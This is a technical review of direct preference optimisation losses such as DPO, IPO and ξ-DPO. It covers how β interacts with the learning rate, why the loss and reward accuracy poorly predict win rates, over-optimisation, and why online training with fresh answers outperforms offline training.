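Whether a direct loss improves a model or damages it depends on other choices besides when to stop training. The DPO paper claimed good results with almost no tuning, but in later experiments the results have depended more on tuning. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* reports that DPO runs on Mistral 7B had similar training curves at every β, but their scores differed sharply on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions graded by a language model. Only a β of 0.01 did fairly well, and some other values left the model worse than it had been after SFT.

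Direct preference losses are hard to tune partly because the learning rate, the number of updates and β all affect how far the policy moves, so changing one alters the best values of the others. It is also hard to tell when the policy has moved too far from the figures that a training run normally reports.

### Compared with SFT and PPO

The cross-entropy loss used in SFT has a fixed target at every position, the recorded token. A developer still has to choose a learning rate and a number of passes over the data, but the loss on held-out answers is a fairly good guide to both. A direct loss has no fixed target and falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. β determines how wide a gap is enough, and in DPO the reference model determines where the gap is measured from.

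PPO has more settings than DPO. Besides a learning rate and a KL coefficient, the developer has to choose how to train the reward model and the value network, how many answers to sample per batch, how many updates to make on each batch and how tightly to limit each step. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, call reinforcement learning "notoriously difficult to tune", and Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, list high sensitivity to settings among the problems of RLHF. So a direct loss can be harder to tune than SFT but still easier than RLHF. PPO is easier to monitor, though, because it samples answers throughout training, and the developer can read them and track the KL divergence with almost no extra computation. With offline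 DPO, the developer has to generate answers separately to get the same information.

### The two roles of β

In RLHF, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and most developers read DPO's β the same way, expecting a smaller value to let the policy move further. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it does two jobs at once. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to the margin is

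−β · σ(−β · Δ)

The β inside the brackets sets the preference scale, meaning the margin that matches a given level of agreement among judges. At 80% agreement, the best margin is 13.9 when β is 0.1 and 139 when β is 0.01. The right scale also depends on how noisy people's choices are, and we cannot separate this noise from the weight of the KL penalty using the data. A β that suits one dataset may therefore not suit another.

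The β in front multiplies the whole gradient. At the start of training the margin is zero and the slope is −β/2, so cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first update ten times smaller if the optimiser applies the gradient without rescaling it. The policy then has ten times as far to go and moves at a tenth of the speed, so it needs roughly a hundred times as many updates, or a learning rate a hundred times higher.

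Real training ends long before that. Kruzhilov models the end with a tolerance τ, the slope below which further updates no longer move a pair noticeably. This one number stands for the noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of updates. Training on a pair stops when the size of the slope has fallen to τ:

β · σ(−β · Δ) = τ

Writing out σ gives 1 + exp(β · Δ) = β/τ, and solving for the margin gives

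stopping Δ = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

The slope is never larger than β/2, so if β is less than 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the model predicts no movement. Above 2τ, the stopping margin rises steeply, peaks when β is about 4.6τ and then declines. With τ at 0.0006, the model predicts no movement when β is 0.001, and a margin of about 424 at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. In this model, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the policy further, as the usual reading suggests, but lowering it from 0.002 to 0.001 keeps the policy from moving at all.

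Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The learning rate was the same in every run. The table compares the formula with averages over held-out pairs:

| β | Predicted stopping margin | Measured mean margin | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
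| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |

The measured values rise and fall as the formula predicts, but the formula is crude. At a β of 0.001 the policy did move, with a KL divergence of 0.35 per token. The predicted margins are upper limits for a single pair and are well above the measured averages. The value of τ comes from the same sweep, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the position of its peak.

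### What AdamW hides

The sweep used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which first divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If β makes every gradient ten times smaller, the running average also becomes ten times smaller, so the factor cancels.

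The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant in AdamW's denominator, normally 0.00000001, outweighs the running average. Kruzhilov estimated from the logs of two runs that the first updates shrink by half when β is about 0.00001 in one run and 0.0000007 in the other. With AdamW, then, the collapse occurs only at β values far below the 0.01 to 0.2 that developers normally try. On UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B barely moved at a β of 0.000001 but learned clearly at 0.001.

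AdamW does not make β and the learning rate independent. As long as β · Δ is small, σ(−β · Δ) stays near one half and every pair keeps almost its full weight, so two runs with different but very small values of β would make nearly the same updates. Below some point, β should stop mattering, and only the learning rate and the number of updates should determine how far the policy moves. A developer who lowers β and sees no change may have reached that point and would need to change the learning rate instead.

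Settings also transfer badly between losses. β multiplies the gradient in KTO and SimPO, as it does in DPO, but IPO's initial slope is −1/β, so a smaller β makes its first updates larger. At a β of 0.01, the initial slope has a magnitude of 0.005 for DPO and 100 for IPO. Under SGD, switching from DPO to IPO without changing the learning rate would make the first update 20,000 times larger.

### Why the loss is a poor guide

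DPO's loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. A margin of 100 with β at 0.01 and a margin of 50 with β at 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far. With β at 0.001, a margin of 100 gives a loss of 0.644, close to the starting value of 0.693, so a policy that has changed greatly can look almost untrained.

Kruzhilov produced such a case with Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. Halving β while doubling the learning rate left the loss curves almost identical, for training and held-out data alike. After six passes, averaged over four runs each, the models compared as follows:

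| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The losses of these two runs would have given a developer no reason to prefer either, yet one had moved about three times as far from the reference model and had a win rate 14 points lower. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed about tenfold in KL divergence. The loss curves do not always match so closely. On Anthropic HH, the held-out losses differed by up to 0.03 early in training. These runs again used SGD, but the loss depends on the same product under any optimiser.

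Keeping β fixed solves only part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues compared the losses of many DPO, IPO and SLiC checkpoints with their win rates and found no strong relationship. Training libraries also commonly report reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. In the same comparison, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO there was a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

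### Low loss and correct ranking

Reward accuracy depends on the reference model as well as the policy. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) instead measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Well-known chat models, some trained with DPO and some with RLHF, mostly scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

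They also calculated how a policy would score at the exact optimum of the DPO or RLHF objective. On one validation set, two 7-billion-parameter DPO models, from the Zephyr and Tulu 2 series, ranked 42% of pairs correctly, compared with an ideal of typically 99%. Length explains some of the gap, since a longer chosen answer starts with a lower probability. But even with probabilities averaged per token, the two models reached only 54% and 53%, compared with ideals of 98% and 97%.

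DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking because its gradient becomes small before the order changes. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 35 below that for the rejected one, which can easily happen if the chosen answer is twice as long. To reverse the order, training must raise the chosen answer's log-probability by more than 35 relative to the rejected one's. With β at 0.1, the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.03 by that point. A low loss guarantees the right order only for pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

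The gap between 42% and 99% probably overstates the failure, because the ideal depends on how many raters preferred each answer, and unanimous labels, even from very few raters, again imply an infinite margin. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model, but moved in opposite directions when it was further away, as they had when Liu and colleagues lowered β.

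*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves more generally that a model's loss can be close to the best achievable while its ranking of answers, based on scores such as the implicit reward, is wrong. The theorem applies to models that must give nearly equal scores to some pairs of answers, such as two that mean almost the same. Suppose the scores of two such answers can differ by at most 0.01. With β at 1, the best achievable loss is 0.688. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but the proof counts the tie as a ranking error. As the maximum difference shrinks, this model's loss approaches the best achievable value, but the tie still counts as an error.

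The proof doesn't support the abstract's claim that reducing the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error high. If a pair's loss is below 0.693, its scores are in the right order. The theorem concerns losses close to the best that a model can reach, which may be far from zero. It also describes a worst case, because confusing two near-synonyms does little harm. The theorem applies equally to reward models, so it gives no reason to prefer RLHF.

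### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied over-optimisation in RLHF by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the first one's labels, then measured how the first model's score changed as they optimised against the second. Direct losses have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found over-optimisation with them too.

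In one study, researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset after a full pass through the data and at four earlier checkpoints. With every loss, the win rate rose with the KL divergence at first, then fell. The decline often began well before the pass ended. Where β let the policy move furthest, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing.

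At a given β, the smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this deterioration than DPO or SLiC, and the largest model showed little or none with IPO. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower at the same β, but some of this advantage may come from how β is scaled, since the same value does not constrain the model equally under different losses.

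A formula that Gao and colleagues had proposed for RLHF also described these results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, it is

win rate = d · (a − b · log d)

This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so the fit supports a rise followed by a fall but not this particular formula. Park and colleagues' length penalty did not prevent the decline, so models were exploiting something besides length.

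The likely cause is the problem that Xu and colleagues showed with their three-answer example. Contradictory labels can cause it even when the reference model gives all three answers equal probability. If one label prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable, so probabilities of 1%, 1% and 98% for A, B and the third answer give the same loss as 50%, 50% and 0%. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single pair of sequences, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

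The reference model should prevent such drift. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why it does so only at first. For small margins, DPO's loss is approximately

0.693 − β · Δ/2 + β² · Δ²/8

The second term pushes the answers apart, and the third limits how far. If the answers came from the current policy, the third term's average gradient would point in the same direction as the KL penalty's. But in offline training, the third term stops acting as a KL penalty once the policy has moved away from the model that wrote the answers, and it can even push probability towards answers outside the data.

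### Adapting β or the margin to each pair

Some remedies start from the observation that no single setting suits every pair. β-DPO, which adjusts β during training, is based on an experiment whose results Fan and colleagues reproduce. When the chosen and rejected answers had similar rewards, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33%. When the rewards were far apart, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%. No single β is therefore ideal for a dataset that mixes both kinds of pair. β-DPO still needs a starting value, so it reduces the search for a good β but doesn't eliminate it.

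Other methods adapt the target margin, SimPO's γ. Mohri and Zhong make it larger when two answers differ more in meaning, so that training does not force a large margin between answers that mean the same thing. RMiPO, the method in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, measures how much the prompt raises each answer's probability and lowers γ when this increase is clearly larger for the chosen answer. The developer then has to set a minimum and a maximum γ instead of a single value, and still has to set β.

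ξ-DPO, which Fan and colleagues propose, goes furthest in removing settings. It divides the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities by the size of their sum:

( avg(chosen) − avg(rejected) ) / | avg(chosen) + avg(rejected) |

Multiplying both averages by β would leave this ratio unchanged, so β drops out. With averages of −0.8 and −0.9, the ratio is 0.1/1.7, or 0.06. Training moves each pair's ratio towards a target ξ, and pulls it back only weakly if it has passed ξ. The developer sets ξ at a percentile of the ratios before training, using the 90th to 95th if a strong reward model chose the pairs and the 97th to 99.9th if a weaker one did.

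Determining a setting from the data takes less work than searching for it. Fan and colleagues report better results than existing methods and little sensitivity to ξ within a sensible range. The developer still has to judge which range applies and choose a learning rate and a stopping point. ξ-DPO also has no reference model to limit drift.

### Separating β from the learning rate

Kruzhilov's own remedy keeps DPO's optimum and changes only how the loss is written. It subtracts the starting value and divides by β:

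L = (1/β) · log( (1 + exp(−β · Δ)) / 2 )

The slope is now −σ(−β · Δ), which is −0.5 at the start for any β. The stopping margin becomes (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ), which always grows as β shrinks, so β again controls how far the policy moves. The loss can also be used to distinguish runs that DPO's loss cannot, such as those with margins of 100 and 50 above, where it is −38 and −19.

This version does not train better models, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it does. Under SGD it is the same as DPO with a different learning rate, and in eight matched pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 the length-controlled win rates did not differ significantly (55.5% and 54.7%). It is useful for monitoring because the centred loss shows how far the policy has moved, but a lower loss does not mean a better model, so the developer has to check for improvement separately. On UltraFeedback, the run with β at 0.01 ended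 with a centred loss about twice as far below zero as the run with β at 0.02, and its win rate was 14 points lower.

### Reweighting and shortening the data

Nguyen and colleagues try to restore the missing KL restraint without sampling new answers. They multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = ( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) · ( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

Pairs that the current policy is still likely to write count for more than pairs it has moved away from. If the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 1 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3, the weight is exp(1 − 3), or about 0.14. In a problem with four options, the regularisation in ordinary DPO could point against the true KL gradient when β was small, while the weighted version stayed closely aligned with it at every β tested. The weights also reportedly reduce over-optimisation in language models, mostly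 when β is small.

The weights can become enormous if both answers gain probability, so the method caps them, which adds another setting to tune. They can also become tiny. If the two log-probabilities fall by 20 in total, the weight is about two billionths and the pair has almost no effect on training. Part of the benefit may therefore come from something like automatic early stopping. Reweighting also doesn't provide judgements of the new answers the policy has started to write.

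Xiao and colleagues change only the data. They argue that a larger margin need not improve what a model writes, since early tokens shape the rest of an answer but count no more than later ones in the loss. Their method, POET, cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, which adds no settings to tune. It raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.9% to 28.4% for a Llama 3 8B base model. For a chat version of Llama 3, the win rate rose only from 65.9% to 70.4%, and the ArenaHard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. The larger gain started from a weak baseline, and plain DPO did nearly as well on the similar Llama 3.1 when Gorbatovski and colleagues searched more widely for good settings, so POET may partly make up for poor tuning.

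### What to sweep and what to monitor

None of these remedies removes the need for a hyperparameter search, and most have been tested mainly by the people who proposed them. For plain DPO, it makes sense to vary β and the learning rate together, since the best value of each depends on the other. β should cover a wide range in multiplicative steps, such as 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, because equal-tuning comparisons have shown that searches that stopped at 0.01 missed better values. Testing these four values with two learning rates takes eight runs. With SGD, the learning rate should also rise as β falls, or smaller β values will look ineffective only because training was too slow.

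Each run should save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data, because the best model may appear after only a quarter of it. Eight runs with four checkpoints each produce 32 candidates, and the highest score among them may be partly luck, so the chosen model should be tested again on separate prompts.

At every checkpoint, the developer should have the policy answer a fixed set of held-out prompts, then use the answers to measure its win rate against the starting model, their average length and an estimate of the KL divergence. If the divergence keeps growing after the win rate has stopped rising, further training is probably doing harm. Plotting win rate against KL divergence for all runs also lets the developer compare different values of β, which can't be done using their losses.

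The loss and reward accuracy help detect faults, such as reversed labels or a run that has not started to learn, but they should not be the basis for choosing which model to keep. A fall in the log-probability of the chosen answers is not reason enough to stop training either. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate at first improved as this log-probability fell below its reference value, and declined only after the log-probability had fallen further.

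## Does the difference come from the reward model or from fresh samples?

Careful tuning may narrow the gap between offline DPO and RLHF, but it can't show whether the gap comes from RLHF's separate reward model or from its use of fresh answers. Online DPO has both features but doesn't use the reinforcement learning algorithm. It applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs of new answers, after a reward model or another judge has picked the better answer in each pair. Experiments that hold one factor fixed suggest that fresh answers account for most of the gap, although a policy can learn from them only if something labels them.

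### The same loss, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They wanted an unlimited supply of preference labels, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on each of four human datasets and treated its predictions as the truth. A preference model takes two answers together and predicts which one people would choose. The large model relabelled the original pairs, and the offline policy trained directly on those labels. For online training, a smaller preference model trained on the same labels and then labelled new pairs as the policy generated them. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

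Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. It also generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline, but used only one online configuration, which earlier work had tuned only for summaries.

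The smaller preference model learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, so it had no extra information about the true preferences. But the comparison changes both the answers and the source of the labels, so Tang and colleagues ran another test to isolate the effect of fresh answers. They saved every pair from an online run along with its label. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduced the run, apart from numerical noise. They then shuffled the pairs. The answers and labels stayed the same, but the policy often trained on answers it was no longer, or not yet, likely to write. Training on the shuffled pairs did little better overall than ordinary offline training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers need not be perfectly fresh.

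The result counts against the idea that online training does better only because it covers a wider range of answers. Tang and colleagues also tested whether poor answers in the original data explained the gap between offline and online training. Offline training barely improved on the SFT model even when a fully trained online policy wrote both answers in every pair. Replacing IPO with SFT on the better answer of each pair still left a gap on most datasets. Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

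Coverage explains part of the difference. On the Chatbot Arena data, training offline on the shuffled pairs came close to the online result. With the SFT loss, it matched the online result, and on two of three tasks the gap narrowed with larger policies. The experiments used T5 models, which are much smaller than current chat models, so the order of the data may matter less at larger scale.

Offline training worked better when the SFT model had written at least one answer in each pair. These answers are fresh when training begins, even if they become stale later. A developer who can't sample throughout training may therefore benefit from collecting labels on the starting model's own answers.

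### How often the answers need refreshing

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the scorer the same and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the training answers. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program checked each final mathematics answer against the correct one, and a public reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the chat answers. A separate copy of the policy wrote the answers, and the researchers replaced its weights with the current ones after every s updates. The value of s was 1 in online training and ranged from 5 to 100 in semi-online training. In offline training the copy never changed, so the starting model wrote all the answers.

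They also compared DPO with GRPO, in which an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of several answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25. GRPO makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable. DPO instead picks one correct and one wrong answer and trains on that pair. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt under either method.

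| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The scores are percentages. The mathematics and chat results come from separate training runs, and GPT-4o judged the chat answers, with a length correction on AlpacaEval 2. With the same scorer for both methods, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in mathematics and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates was enough, giving 58.9%. In chat, refreshing that rarely made training unstable, but refreshing every 5 updates gave 49.8% on ArenaHard, nearly matching online DPO.

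Neither online DPO nor GRPO was consistently better. When both have fresh answers and the same scorer, the choice between a direct loss and a reinforcement learning algorithm seems to matter little. The experiment isolates the effect of fresh answers less cleanly than the shuffling test, because some of the DPO runs also updated the reference model. Updating it loosens the restraint on the policy, which may account for part of the gain.

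Lanchantin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to online or semi-online DPO brought no benefit in mathematics. They attributed this to the log-probability of the chosen answers, which commonly falls under DPO but did not fall much with fresh answers. However, fresh answers also give a policy more opportunity to exploit the scorer's faults. In the chat runs, answers generally grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the researchers had to correct for length when they chose a checkpoint. The Math500 score of the model trained online on chat alone also fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

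### A judge in place of the reward model

A developer can label fresh answers without training a reward model. In online AI feedback (OAIF), which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt and a language model picks the better one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that developers can then update the policy with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. Because the language model judges new answers as the policy changes, the training data continues to reflect what the policy writes.

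OAIF drops the reward model but still relies on a judge to score answers. The judge is typically a stronger model than the policy, according to *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024), and it adds knowledge that the original preference pairs may not contain. A gain over offline DPO on human labels could therefore come from fresh answers, the judge's knowledge, or a match between the judge's preferences and the evaluator's. A fair test of the effect of fresh answers would have the same judge label the offline pairs too.

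A choice between two answers also doesn't show how much better one is. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI judge's numerical scores agreed with people more often than its choices between pairs did. Their method uses the scores to weight an SFT loss on fresh answers, and it outperformed OAIF in their tests.

Some methods let the policy judge its own answers. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* describes two examples, self-rewarding language models and Self-Judge, both of which train with DPO on the resulting labels. This removes the need for an outside judge, but the policy may fail to detect its own mistakes.

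### How well each kind of reward ranks answers

A model trained with DPO can also score answers, using what is called its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) that the implicit reward ranked answers less well than an explicit reward model when the data differed from the training set. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats this as a drawback of DPO's simpler training.

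Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this comparison changes two things. DPO's reward is a sum over tokens instead of one score for the whole answer, and it is measured relative to a reference model. They therefore trained three scorers on the TL;DR summaries, all from the same SFT checkpoint. The first gave each summary a single score, the second used the summary's total log-probability, and the third used DPO's implicit reward. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell with each change.

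They then had each scorer pick the best of N new summaries from an SFT or DPO policy. As N grew, the scorers' results came to rank in the same order as their accuracy on held-out pairs. The implicit reward is therefore at a disadvantage even on familiar kinds of answers, which may explain its weakness on unfamiliar ones.

Tang and colleagues also found that their preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size. On the training pairs, the preference models reached about 70% to 90% accuracy, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. The preference models had an advantage because they read both answers together. They were also more accurate on the answers from online runs, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data.

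Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote better answers even though they ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly. Training a policy to classify the old pairs better is therefore unlikely to close the gap. A more accurate separate scorer could still help by labelling new answers correctly.

Swamy and colleagues tested the combined effect of a reward model and fresh samples. In their main comparison, a Pythia SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on that pair. The win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than with offline DPO, which used the same settings but trained on the human-labelled pairs used to train the reward model.

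They repeated the comparison with a dataset in which the SFT model had written every summary and GPT-4o had supplied the labels. Training on the SFT model's summaries with the reward model's labels gave roughly the same result as ordinary offline DPO, so replacing the labels brought no clear benefit when the original summaries already came from the policy's starting point. The reward model became useful once the policy had changed, since a further round of training on its labels for new summaries from the DPO model still improved the result.

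The word "online" means different things in these studies. Swamy and colleagues sampled each batch of summaries before a round of training, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. Swamy and colleagues' main gain came from training on the policy's own answers instead of other systems' answers. Lanchantin and colleagues' main gain came from keeping the policy's answers up to date. A developer may be able to get both gains.

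### Testing whether judging is easier than writing

A reward model trained on the same pairs can't add information about what people prefer, and neither can sampling from the policy. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model helps because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training first finds a simple scorer, then looks for a policy that scores well under it. This narrows the search, whereas offline DPO searches all the policies that the network can represent. The argument resembles Shi and colleagues' argument about sparse rewards, but Swamy and colleagues apply it even when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture. They assume that networks need less data to learn simple functions than complex ones.

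The hypothesis predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When the models wrote two-word summaries, the online method's lead shrank to about one point at most. It had no lead when summaries were judged by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A scorer would need to know the human summary to apply this measure, and a model that knew it could simply write it out.

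Other results support the same conclusion. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, as we would expect if judging summaries is simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely raised the win rate, so the gain did not come from more training examples alone.

These tests support the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. The gap in difficulty between writing and judging is smaller for two-word summaries, but such short summaries also leave less room for a policy to drift. All the experiments used small Pythia models on one task. The hypothesis also doesn't fully explain Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, in which the pairs kept the same scorer's labels but lost most of the benefit. These results could both hold if a simple scorer provides a better target and fresh answers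 help training reach it.

### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF, when both fit the preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, arrive at the same policy under three conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same rewards, training must find the exact optimum at every stage, and the network must be able to represent the best policy. The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage of the possible answers.

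Coverage does not matter to the theorem because the theorem describes only the best solutions, not how training reaches them. Much of the case against offline training still depends on coverage. If the data never compare some answers, several policies can have the same lowest loss. In RLHF, the KL penalty on fresh answers then helps keep the policy near the reference model, while offline DPO may settle on a policy that favours an answer nobody has judged.

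According to Gopalan and colleagues, Song and colleagues argued that DPO needs a coverage condition to find the best policy. The condition is that no policy the network can represent makes any answer more than C times as probable as the reference model does. If the reference model gives each of three answers a third of the probability, C is 3, because no probability can exceed one. For a language model, C can be extremely large. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 10^−35 and another policy could produce it every time, C is at least 10^35.

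Coverage is not a complete explanation either. Swamy and colleagues note that earlier work added a KL penalty on fresh answers to DPO without fully closing the gap with online methods. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail even with perfect coverage, unlimited data and exact optimisation, if the policy is not flexible enough. In their example, the policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the three answers probabilities in proportion to these weights:

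best answer: exp(−θ)  middle answer: exp(θ)  worst answer: 1

The best, middle and worst answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and θ starts at zero, so all three are equally likely. Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between the middle and worst answers. People prefer the middle one 73% of the time, and with β at 1, DPO matches that rate by raising θ to 1. The middle answer's probability rises from 33% to 67%, but the best answer's falls to 9%, because θ controls both. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. If almost all the comparisons were between the best and middle answers, DPO would raise the best answer's probability to 51%.

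RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way, because it can always leave the policy unchanged, which incurs no KL penalty. This advantage depends on learning the reward accurately, which the example takes for granted. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis also assumes a large β, so that the policy stays close to the reference model. The example has only one adjustable number, far fewer than a large language model, and it does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

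Their remedy, AuxDPO, needs no reward model. It gives every training answer an extra adjustable number, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. If others can reproduce this gain, the policy's limited flexibility is a weaker reason to keep a reward model.

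Yang and colleagues propose a different limit on the equivalence. They assume that people's choices follow Bradley-Terry and require the reference model to satisfy this condition for every pair:

log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected) > −(reward gap) / β

If the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1, training can overcome a reference model's preference for the rejected answer of up to 10 in log-probability. If the reference model favours that answer by 12, the best RLHF policy still favours it by 2, and so does the policy with the lowest DPO loss. Both methods therefore lead to the same policy, but that policy is no longer guaranteed to rank the two answers as people do. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have different objectives in such cases, but their own formula for the RLHF optimum doesn't support this.

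The equivalence also requires setting β correctly. Kruzhilov shows that DPO's β corresponds to the weight of RLHF's KL penalty divided by the scale of the noise in people's choices. If that scale is 2 instead of the usual 1, a KL weight of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 0.05. An experiment that uses the same number for β and the KL weight may therefore constrain the two methods to different degrees.

### What fresh answers cost

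The methods differ in how much text they generate, where new labels come from and how many networks they need besides the policy:

| Method | Answers generated during training | Source of new labels | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | none | none | reference model, or its stored probabilities |
| Semi-online DPO | in batches between refreshes | reward model or other scorer | reference model and scorer |
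| Online DPO | for every update | reward model or other scorer | reference model and scorer |
| OAIF | two per prompt for every update | language model judge | reference model and judge |
| GRPO | a group per prompt for every update | reward model or other scorer | reference model and scorer |
| PPO | for every batch | reward model | reference model, reward model and value network |

A program that checks answers uses almost no memory, and a judge hosted by another company uses none of the developer's memory. The copy of the policy that generates answers can also require separate hardware. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating answers.

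Online DPO saves less computation than one might expect from its simple loss, because it still has to generate text, which took most of PPO's training time in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. Its updates use less memory than GRPO's because they train the policy on only two answers per prompt instead of the whole group. In semi-online training, the generator can also generate all the answers for the next few updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights.

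Labelling costs depend on how often the answers change. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs used 1,000 prompts and lasted up to 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes, which requires around 47,000 new pairs of answers. At the prices Lambert gives, human labels would cost at least $47,000, and labels from a strong language model less than $470. People would also have to label each batch before training could continue. A reward model needs its own training run, but after that, labelling only requires computing scores.

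### Which combinations still count as direct

A direct method can sample new answers, since "direct" means only that it has no separate reward model. A 2026 paper by He and colleagues sorts online versions of direct losses by the source of their labels, which can be a reward model, people, an AI judge or the policy itself.

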